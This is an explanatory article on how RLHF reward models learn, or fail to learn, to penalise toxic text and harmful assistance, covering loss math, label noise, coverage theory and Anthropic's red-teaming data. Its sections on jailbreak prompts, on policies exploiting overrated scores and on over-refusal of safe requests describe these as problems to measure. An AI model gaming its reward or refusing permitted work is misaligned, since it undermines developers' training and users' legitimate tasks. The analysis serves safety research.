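# Toxic examples in reward-model training data and the reliability of the reward signal

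## How a reward model learns to score harmful text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, and with only that training it will also produce insults and falsehoods, because the internet contains plenty of both. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses a large number of these judgments to train a network called the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to predict human preference. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise that score. Papers from the AI developer Anthropic use the name "preference model" for the same thing as a reward model.

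Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of human raters. It can grade hundreds of thousands of new responses that no human will read, and the language model trained on those scores can learn the reward model's mistakes about harmful text.

### The training pipeline

Developers usually begin with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from such a model. They collected preference pairs, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, on the reward model's scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still present this as the standard pipeline.

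A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response, which produced helpfulness data. Others did red teaming, deliberately trying to draw harmful responses out of the model, and picked the more harmful of the two. In the resulting harmlessness data, the response the worker picked is therefore the rejected one. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used that only to drop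 the weakest preferences and gave the remaining pairs equal weight, so a rude remark and a death threat can receive the same "rejected" label.

To train the reward model, developers copy a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network's weights until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

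In the last step the policy writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

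Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The policy is $\pi$, and the model it started from is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Zeng and colleagues give a closed form for the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reward model scores a harmful response one point too high, that response ends up about seven times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored responses. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have omitted the penalty, so their training signal came almost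 entirely from the reward model.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores, but it depends on the same kind of labelled pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. A line of algebra then turns the probability into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The training loss, the number that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability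 that the model assigns to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})\right)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected response.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights in the network.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
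- $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Training averages the loss over all pairs in the dataset.

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the score of one response minus the score of the other. It fixes both the predicted preference and the loss:

| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance that people prefer the chosen response | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
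| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A confident mistake produces about sixty times as much loss as an equally confident correct answer.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to both scores in a pair leaves the margin, the prediction and the loss unchanged. The added constant can differ between prompts, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Many scoring functions therefore fit the same data equally well, and scores of 2 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about explosives don't show which answer is worse. Developers have to set any fixed reference point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Bai and colleagues, who call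 raw scores "not directly meaningful", compared differences when they tested their model for gender bias.

A reward model's scores only order responses and have no natural zero point. In principle, this matters little for training a policy, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. But it does mean that there is no natural threshold below which a response counts as harmful. A guard classifier has such a threshold because it is trained to label text safe or unsafe.

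The word "chosen" can mislead. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong. Suppose a user asks for an abusive message to send to a colleague, and the model offers a mild insult and a threat of violence. If the labeller prefers the insult, it enters the data as the chosen response, and training raises its score relative to the threat, even though the pair doesn't show that declining would have been better than either.

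Which answer counts as better also depends on the developer's instructions to the labellers. For potentially harmful requests to InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluation. A labeller who followed the training instructions perfectly could therefore prefer a harmful answer.

The rule is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind it: preferences depend only on score differences, and they are transitive, so if response A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Real preferences violate both assumptions. Developers keep the rule because it yields a simple loss that has worked well enough.

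### Toxic text and harmful assistance

Bai and colleagues asked their red teamers for two kinds of harmful response. One is toxic language, which covers abuse, hatred and threats. The other is help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery.

Toxic text and harmful assistance can look nothing alike. Much of the harm in toxic text is in its wording, so a reward model can probably recognise some of it from vocabulary and tone. A plan for a robbery may be courteous, accurate and well organised, all features that labellers of helpfulness data reward. To score harmful assistance correctly, the model has to respond to what the user wants and what the answer would let them do.

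People also find the second kind harder to label. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. They noted, for example, that toxic output is harmful in a public chatbot but might be useful as data for training a better toxicity detector.

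### Four kinds of preference pair

What a reward model can learn from a harmful response depends on the response it is paired with, because the loss is computed on pairs of responses. The number of harmful examples in a dataset is therefore not enough to tell what the model can learn from them.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | What the label teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against unsafe | A refusal or a harmless answer | A harmful response | Harm loses to safety |
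| Both safe | The more useful answer | The less useful answer | Quality, with nothing about harm |
| Both unsafe | The less harmful response | The more harmful response | Degrees of harm |
| Helpful answer against needless refusal | An answer to a harmless request | A refusal of that request | Refusing is not always right |

*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used set of pairs for testing reward models, includes 200 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, 100 on dangerous requests and 100 on offensive ones. The chosen response is a refusal by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The rejected one comes from a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and the test's builders checked by hand that the response was dangerous or offensive. Pairs with both responses safe make up much of ordinary helpfulness data. Red teaming produces pairs with both responses unsafe when an attack gets the model to offer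 two harmful responses at once.

Testing whether a model refuses safe requests, known as over-refusal, requires separate prompts. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be typical) and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. *RewardBench* turns these into 250 pairs in which refusing is the wrong choice and 154 in which it is right.

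A reward model needs to do well on both safe-against-unsafe pairs and needless-refusal pairs, because one that simply scores every refusal higher gets all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives an example. For a request about someone's email, a reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored the refusal higher, apparently treating the request as a breach of privacy. Models trained on helpfulness data, alone or in a mixture, scored the informative answer higher.

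### How to tell whether the scores are reliable

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%, and a reward model can't reach 100% on most human data because the labels conflict. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their judgments reached 72.4% accuracy on those same labellers and 69.6% on others. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 62% for a reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 and 66% for a simpler linear one, both on Anthropic's public data. Both figures are better than they look, given how often people disagree about which response is better.

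Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. One of Bai and colleagues' late reward models scored 74% on pairs of responses from their earliest assistant and 67% on pairs from their latest, where it had to choose between better responses. Accuracies from different test sets are therefore not comparable, and a single average can hide a failure on one type of pair.

A stricter test gives the reward model several responses, one of them correct, and counts a success only if the correct one gets the highest score. With four responses, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that scores the correct response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The test also resembles best-of-N sampling, a real use of reward models, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 2* as generating N responses and keeping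 the one with the top score.

Calibration takes into account the size of the margin, which both of those measures ignore but the policy's training uses. Among pairs with a margin of 1, the higher-scoring response should be the preferred one 73% of the time; if the true figure is 60%, the model is overconfident by 13 percentage points. To compute a calibration error, evaluators group the pairs by predicted probability, take the gap between the predicted and actual success rates in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

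Bai and colleagues claimed this only for conversations like the training data. On a separate set of comparisons, their reward model was right 86% of the time, but it scored a fluent, subtly false account of American elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. A person had written the false account, while all the training responses had come from language models. The researchers suspect that this difference caused the failure, which would make it an out-of-distribution error, meaning an error on material unlike the training examples.

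The last measure is how often a policy trained on the score produces harmful responses under red teaming, and how often it refuses harmless requests. These tests are slow and expensive, and their results mix the reward model's faults with faults from the rest of the training run, but they come closest to measuring what developers want to know. A test set contains responses already collected, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the policy can earn more reward by producing it without behaving any better.

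A reward model's loss only compares responses that someone has paired, which raises three questions about harmful text. First, why does the model need labelled harmful examples, and could it learn to score harm from helpfulness data instead? Second, if it does need them, how many are enough, and does it matter whether they are toxic text or harmful assistance, and which responses they are paired with? Third, are the scores still reliable when a policy produces a kind of harm that no labeller ever marked?

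## Why the training loss leaves unlabelled harm unscored

A reward model with only two adjustable weights is enough to show why the Bradley–Terry loss needs harmful examples. Suppose it computes the score of a response as

$$r = a\,h + b\,t$$

where $h$ is how well the response satisfies the request and $t$ is how harmful it is. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. A developer who wants refusals of dangerous requests needs $b$ to be negative, and far enough below zero that the penalty for harm exceeds the bonus for helpfulness.

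Real reward models can have billions of weights, but some come close to this form. A common design freezes the pretrained network and trains only a small final layer, so the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is here, but with thousands of features instead of two. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this design to justify its own linear theory.

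### Pairs that leave the harm weight alone

For any preference pair, let $\Delta h$ and $\Delta t$ be the chosen response's values minus the rejected response's. The margin is $m = a\,\Delta h + b\,\Delta t$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, and its slopes with respect to the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta h, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta t$$

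Training moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so a pair can change $b$ only if its two responses differ in harm. In a dataset of ordinary questions with harmless answers, every $\Delta t$ is zero and $b$ keeps its starting value. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. The loss on every pair is the same whether $b$ is −5, 0 or +5, and so is the accuracy on any test set from the same source.

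Suppose training sets $a = 2$ and leaves $b$ at 0. A user asks for a plan to rob a bank. A full plan has $h = 1$ and $t = 1$ and scores 2, while a refusal has $h = 0$ and $t = 0$ and scores 0. The model applies what it learned about helpfulness and predicts that people would prefer the plan 88% of the time, although no label ever favoured a harmful response.

Labels can also push $b$ the wrong way. Some helpfulness data contain harmful requests, and labellers told to put helpfulness first, as OpenAI's were for InstructGPT, may choose the response that complies. Such a pair has $\Delta h = 1$ and $\Delta t = 1$, so it raises both weights. If labellers choose compliance in 95% of these comparisons, the best-fitting margin is 2.94. Ordinary pairs hold $a$ at 2, so $b$ settles at 0.94 and the model rewards harm. If they choose it in only 88%, the rate helpfulness alone predicts, $b$ stays at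 0 and the model still doesn't penalise harm.

In a real network, $\Delta t$ is the difference the network represents, which may be smaller than the difference a person sees. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) separates the size of a reward model's update into how wrong the current prediction is and how far apart the two responses are in the network's internal representation. Two sets of instructions that differ in one dangerous step may be close together in that representation, in which case the label changes the weights very little.

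### When the share of harmful pairs matters

Helpfulness and harmlessness data can give opposite labels to the same kind of comparison. Take the extreme case, in which the model can't tell which source a pair came from. Harmlessness labels always favour refusal and helpfulness labels always favour compliance. Let $p$ be the harmlessness pairs' share of these comparisons, and $m$ the score for refusal minus the score for compliance. The average loss is

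$$-p\,\ln\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\ln\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$, which reaches zero when the predicted preference for refusal equals the share of labels that favour it. The fitted margin is therefore

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A developer can shift this margin without more data by multiplying the loss on every harmlessness pair by a weight $w$. The margin becomes $\ln\left(wp/(1-p)\right)$.

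| Share of harmlessness pairs | Fitted margin for refusal | Margin if each harmlessness pair counts nine times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 |

The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so a 10% share leads to a margin of −2.20 whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. No share is correct in this extreme case, because a model that can't tell the contexts apart has one margin for all requests. Raising $p$ makes it favour refusing harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

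The formula also assumes that refusal and compliance are compared only with each other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. If the data contain every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others.

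Borda count can reverse the result of a direct comparison. Suppose 60% of the labels come from people judging helpfulness and 40% from people judging harmlessness, and the candidates are a dangerous recipe, a refusal and a string of gibberish. The helpfulness labellers rank them in that order, while the harmlessness labellers put the refusal first, the gibberish second and the recipe last. The recipe then beats each of the other two in 60% of direct comparisons. The refusal beats the recipe only 40% of the time but always beats the gibberish, so its average win rate is 70%, against the recipe's 60%. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations puts the refusal about 0.3 points ahead. Without the gibberish, the recipe would lead by 0.41. The share of harmlessness labels is the same in both cases, so that share alone doesn't determine the score.

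Borda count also tends to underweight extremes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In this example, every harmlessness labeller already ranks the recipe last, so a far deadlier recipe would lose no more comparisons and get the same score. Pooled labels can also violate the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences are transitive. No single score can then fit all the results, because the score differences around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this problem can remain even if the network's representation preserves every distinction between responses.

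The conflict disappears if the model can tell the contexts apart, because it can then learn one margin for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, each from its own labels. The share then affects only how precisely the model estimates each margin. Real prompts contain plenty of clues to the context. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness scored much worse than chance on the other quality, but that models trained on a mixture learned both. Larger models were also much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture, perhaps because they are better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

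Jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, make the contexts harder to separate. On a set of these prompts, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate fell to 25.1% for a model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. It fell to 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data, but that model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

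They also trained a model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each response, so that conflicting labels produce a wide spread. Ranking responses by the bottom of the spread lowered the rate to 13.4%, but helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower than with the ordinary mixed model. The method did not require a record of which source each label came from.

### When the number of harmful pairs matters

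Share determines where the fitted margin ends up when labels conflict. Count determines how far the estimate is likely to be from that value. Suppose that $n$ pairs carry information about $b$, that the two responses in each pair differ in harm by $d$ and are equally helpful, and that people prefer the less harmful one with probability $s$. The curvature of the loss gives the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of $b$:

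$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,d^2\,s(1-s)}}$$

With $d = 1$ and $s = 0.9$, the true value of $b$ is −2.20. A thousand pairs give a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimate will usually fall between −2.4 and −2.0. Ten pairs give a standard error of about 1.05 and a usual range of −4.3 to −0.1, which covers both a severe penalty and almost none. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because there is a 35% chance that all ten labels will agree. The loss then keeps falling as $b$ goes to minus infinity, so the estimate depends on when training stops.

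A million helpfulness pairs don't reduce this error, because they all have $d = 0$. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a related result for ordinary logistic regression. When one of the two outcomes is rare, precision depends on the number of rare cases and not on the size of the whole dataset. Discarding most of the common cases may not reduce precision at all, and copying the rare ones can reduce it. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because Wang's rare cases are rare outcomes, whereas rare harmful pairs are rare inputs. The warning about copying still applies, since ten pairs repeated a hundred times contain only ten human judgments. Similarly, the weight $w$ can correct for harmful pairs being a small share of the data, but it can't make up for having too few of them.

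In the formula, halving $d$ quadruples the number of pairs needed if $s$ stays the same, so the choice of partner also matters. A refusal paired with a threat has a large $d$, while two threats of similar severity have a small one and provide little evidence about whether threats should score below refusals.

### Wrong labels limit the margin

Labelling errors work like a conflicting source of data. If everyone would prefer the safe response but a random fraction $q$ of the labels are flipped, the best-fitting margin is

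$$m_{\max} = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The limit is 4.60 when 1% of labels are wrong, 2.94 at 5%, 2.20 at 10% and 1.10 at 25%. More data with the same error rate brings the estimate closer to the limit but doesn't raise the limit. The safe response still gets the higher reward as long as the error rate $q$ is below one half, so pairwise accuracy on similar pairs can look perfect.

Flipped labels can make the reward model score a helpful but harmful answer above a refusal. Suppose ordinary data has fixed the helpfulness weight $a$ at 3, and the model learns the harm weight $b$ from pairs of equally helpful responses that differ in harm by 1. With 10% of the labels flipped, $b$ can fall no lower than −2.20, so a fully helpful, fully harmful answer scores 0.8, while a refusal scores 0. With 1% flipped, $b$ can reach −4.60 and the same answer scores −1.6.

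Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If all their disagreements came from random mistakes, and both groups made them equally often, each would be wrong about 25% of the time and the limit would be about 1.1. This estimate is too pessimistic for obvious abuse, since much of the disagreement must have concerned responses of similar quality. It may be too optimistic for harmful assistance that labellers fail to recognise. If most labellers prefer a polished set of dangerous instructions because they miss the danger, $q$ exceeds one half for that kind of response and the model learns to reward it.

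### Clear pairs and close pairs

Given the choice, it is not obvious whether a developer should collect harmful responses that are plainly worse than their partners or only slightly worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for clear differences. They start from the fact that most datasets record each comparison once, as a win or a loss, even if people would split 60 to 40. They then calculate the mean squared error between the loss computed from single labels and the loss that the true preference probabilities would give:

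$$\mathrm{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(P) + (\mathbb{E}[P]-1)^2\right]\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[m^2\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that people prefer the chosen response and $m$ is the reward model's margin. The bracket shrinks as preferences become stronger and more uniform, and Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with large, consistent differences make better training data.

The formula multiplies two averages as if $P$ and $m$ were unrelated, but the same analysis defines $P$ as $\sigma(m)$. For a single pair, the squared error is $(1-P)^2m^2$. This is zero when the pair has no margin, since the loss is then the same whichever response wins. The error rises until the margin reaches about 1.3, then falls. This is a reason to prefer very clear pairs to moderately clear ones, but not to discard the closest pairs.

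The experimental evidence is stronger. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's data, sorted the pairs by the size of the margin that model gave them, and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. They then trained policies on these reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. For policies built on Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80.1% with all the data to 89.8% with the top 60%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.3% to 75.0% with the top half. Performance usually peaked at 50% to 60% of the data and fell with further filtering. The researchers attribute this fall to the remaining preferences being too simple.

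These are the best results from several settings, so they probably overstate the benefit. Deleting 40% of the Mistral data at random also raised the win rate, to 68.8%, which suggests that a difference of a few points may be chance. The reward models' accuracy on test pairs barely changed. Lin and colleagues did find a rise in what they call calibrated accuracy, but this is the average probability that the model assigns to the labelled winner, so it can rise simply because the margins grow.

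Label noise explains at least part of the gain. When GPT-4 relabelled 512 pairs, its labels matched the originals for less than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest margins, and for 83% in the fifth with the largest. Discarding low-margin pairs therefore removes many doubtful labels.

How strongly a pair affects training depends on the model's current margin $m$ for that pair, because each update carries the factor $1-\sigma(m)$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.05 at a margin of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in preference for hard examples, because pairs that the model already separates with confidence have almost no further effect. A refusal paired with a violent threat may start with a margin near zero and produce large updates, then have little effect once the model separates the two. If a pair is mislabelled,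 the margin for the wrong label becomes more negative as the model learns the right answer, so the factor climbs towards 1 and the error continues to affect the weights.

In the standard-error formula, widening the gap in harm raises $d$ but also pushes $s$ towards 1, where $s(1-s)$ is small. For a fixed $b$, a pair is most informative about the harm weight when about 92% of people agree on the answer. To learn which of two mildly harmful responses is worse, the model still needs close comparisons, which require careful labels.

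### What the theorems guarantee

The toy model's free weight is an example of a general problem called partial identifiability, in which several answers fit the data equally well however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function from rewards to observations, so data from that source can't distinguish two rewards that produce the same observations. For noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons, the paper proves that the reward can take any value on behaviour that can't occur in the training environment.

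A language model could in principle write any text, so a harmful response is never impossible. But if nobody compares that response with another, the training loss doesn't constrain its score, just as it wouldn't constrain the score of an impossible response. Skalse and colleagues also consider using a reward in a different environment from the one where it was learned. They conclude that if the two environments lead to very different situations, there can be no guarantee, and the scores will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

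One of their results is that perfectly consistent labels can reveal less than noisy ones. When people disagree more about close pairs than about distant ones, the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two responses are. If every labeller always prefers a refusal over both a mild insult and a death threat, those comparisons show only that the refusal is better. Comparing the insult and the threat directly would show which is worse, but unanimous labels would still not show how much worse.

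Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study finite datasets, with a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. They record which differences the data contain in a matrix, which for the toy model is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta h_i^2 & \Delta h_i\,\Delta t_i\\ \Delta h_i\,\Delta t_i & \Delta t_i^2\end{pmatrix}$$

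The theorem limits the error in the weights, but it measures that error through $\Sigma$. If no pair differs in harm, the second row and column of $\Sigma$ are zero, so an error of any size in $b$ adds nothing to the measured error. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* avoids this problem by assuming that the data contain differences in every direction, but that assumption fails for a helpfulness-only dataset.

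Directions that the data rarely cover are dangerous too, not only those that are absent. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring one falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. A pessimistic version, which subtracts a penalty from the scores of poorly covered responses, closes the gap as the dataset grows. They suggest that the penalty in ordinary RLHF for moving away from the starting policy has roughly the same effect. Their analysis also suggests collecting new data by asking labellers to compare responses whose difference the existing pairs cover worst.

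A reward model can have a low average error and still have a large error on harmful text. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of squared errors in the fitted margins over all the training pairs. That total doesn't grow with the number of pairs, so the average error falls as the dataset gets larger. But if ten pairs in 100,000 involve harm, much of the total could still fall on those ten. The bound also doesn't cover responses outside the training pairs.

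Training a policy can magnify such an error. Suppose a kind of harmful response makes up one in a thousand of the responses used to train the reward model, and the model's squared error on it is 10. It adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. If the trained policy writes that kind of response half the time, it adds 5, because the response is now 500 times as common. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest such ratio, here 500, the coverage coefficient.

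Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every policy, including policies that write things the starting model almost never would. RLHF with a separate reward model needs it bounded only for policies close to the starting model, provided the penalty keeps the policy close. This advantage is limited because they also show that the ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted distance. Anthropic's penalty weight of 0.001 permits a lot of distance.

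The theorems suggest remedies other than collecting more pairs. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone, as long as each resolves something the other doesn't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example with a model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response. Pairwise comparisons can't determine both, because shifting all the averages by the same amount, or scaling the averages and spreads by the same factor, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Adding labels for whether a single response meets each of two fixed thresholds makes the averages and spreads unique. For harmful text, one such threshold could be whether the response is acceptable at all.

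### What pretraining may already supply

The main objection to the toy model is that it has no pretraining. A reward model starts as a language model trained on text that includes a great deal of abuse and condemnation of abuse, so it very likely has features that correspond to toxicity before anyone labels a pair. Training on ordinary helpfulness data may even set the weights on some of these features. Labellers mark down rude answers, and if the network represents abuse as an extreme kind of rudeness, it will give abuse lower scores too. The penalty may carry over less well to harmful assistance, which can share most of its features with good answers.

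A small number of labels may also be enough if the pretrained network represents harm with few features. If a single feature covers all harmful text, a thousand pairs estimate its weight with a standard error of about 0.11. If harm is spread over fifty unrelated features, the same thousand pairs provide only twenty pairs per feature, and the standard error of each weight rises to about 0.75. The number of examples a developer needs therefore depends on how the network represents harm, which the loss function doesn't determine.

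Early work at Anthropic offers some support for the objection. Bai and colleagues found that a detector for unusual inputs could reject most strange and harmful requests after seeing few or no harmful examples. But the detector judged requests, while a reward model has to judge responses. Such a detector also responds to unfamiliarity, so it might miss a harmful request in familiar wording.

Pretraining may not give a reward model the values the developer wants. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models and found systematic differences in the values that their scores favoured. The researchers traced these differences to the underlying language models, and the differences persisted when they trained their own reward models with the source and amount of preference data controlled. So when the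 labels don't determine a weight, its value can depend on which language model the reward model started from. The derivation shows that the training loss won't correct wrong scores for harm if the training data contains no harmful examples, but it doesn't show that the scores will be wrong.

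## How developers put harmful examples into reward training

In all the methods below, developers use labelled harmful responses at some stage rather than relying on pretraining to supply the penalty for harm. Since 2022, language models have increasingly replaced people as the source of these labels.

A training recipe suggests which steps a developer thought were necessary, but it is weaker evidence that they were. Developers usually change the data, the model and the training method together, so a recipe seldom shows what each change contributed. They also choose what to publish. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method in unusual detail, but they warn that the content rules in their experiments are a simplified example and don't match any real ones.

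### Anthropic's red-teaming data

Anthropic collected its 2022 comparisons in three rounds, and nearly all the harmful examples came from the first. In that round, workers talked with an early assistant that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, a reward model trained on first-round data selected the best of several responses, usually 16, before workers saw them. In the third, workers talked with policies trained by RLHF, and Bai and colleagues replaced these policies roughly every week for about five weeks.

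| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Harmlessness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

The later rounds kept the 42,000 early judgments but added very little about the harmful responses of better models. Those responses are likely to be more fluent and more accurate than a weaker model's, and the reward model had to score them mainly from what it had learned about the weaker model's attempts.

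Bai and colleagues let workers judge harm by their own intuitions instead of giving them a definition, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, closely checked one. They chose workers for the quality of their writing and only afterwards measured how often those workers agreed with the researchers. The agreement was 63%, which they called poor compared with similar projects.

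Red teamers also shaped the rest of the conversation, which continued from whichever response they picked as more harmful, so conversations got worse from turn to turn. A typical conversation has about four comparisons, and all but the first come after a response already marked as more harmful. Many of the later pairs probably contain two harmful responses, which teach degrees of harm but not how to steer a conversation back to safety.

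Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully exploit the model. They came to regret it because they believe the design made it harder to train policies that were both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue each conversation from the better response.

The work can also upset the people who do it. Bai and colleagues warned workers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. At an early stage, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. If the first round's red teaming was spread in the same way, each of those workers read and judged around 1,700 pairs, looking for the worse response every time. Mu and colleagues cite cost and delay as their reasons for automating the work, but automation also means that fewer people have to read this material.

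### AI labels for harmlessness

Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments in Constitutional AI, published in December 2022. The model read a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and judged which response fit the principle better. These judgments became the reward model's harmlessness data, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

The harmful responses stayed in the data, and only the source of the labels changed. Mistakes made by different people partly cancel out, but a single labelling model may make the same mistake on every response of a certain kind. More data then makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

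Mu and colleagues object that Constitutional AI's principles are too general. An instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the labelling model, but a developer releasing a product needs to specify which requests the model should refuse and in what tone.

### Two reward models for Llama 2

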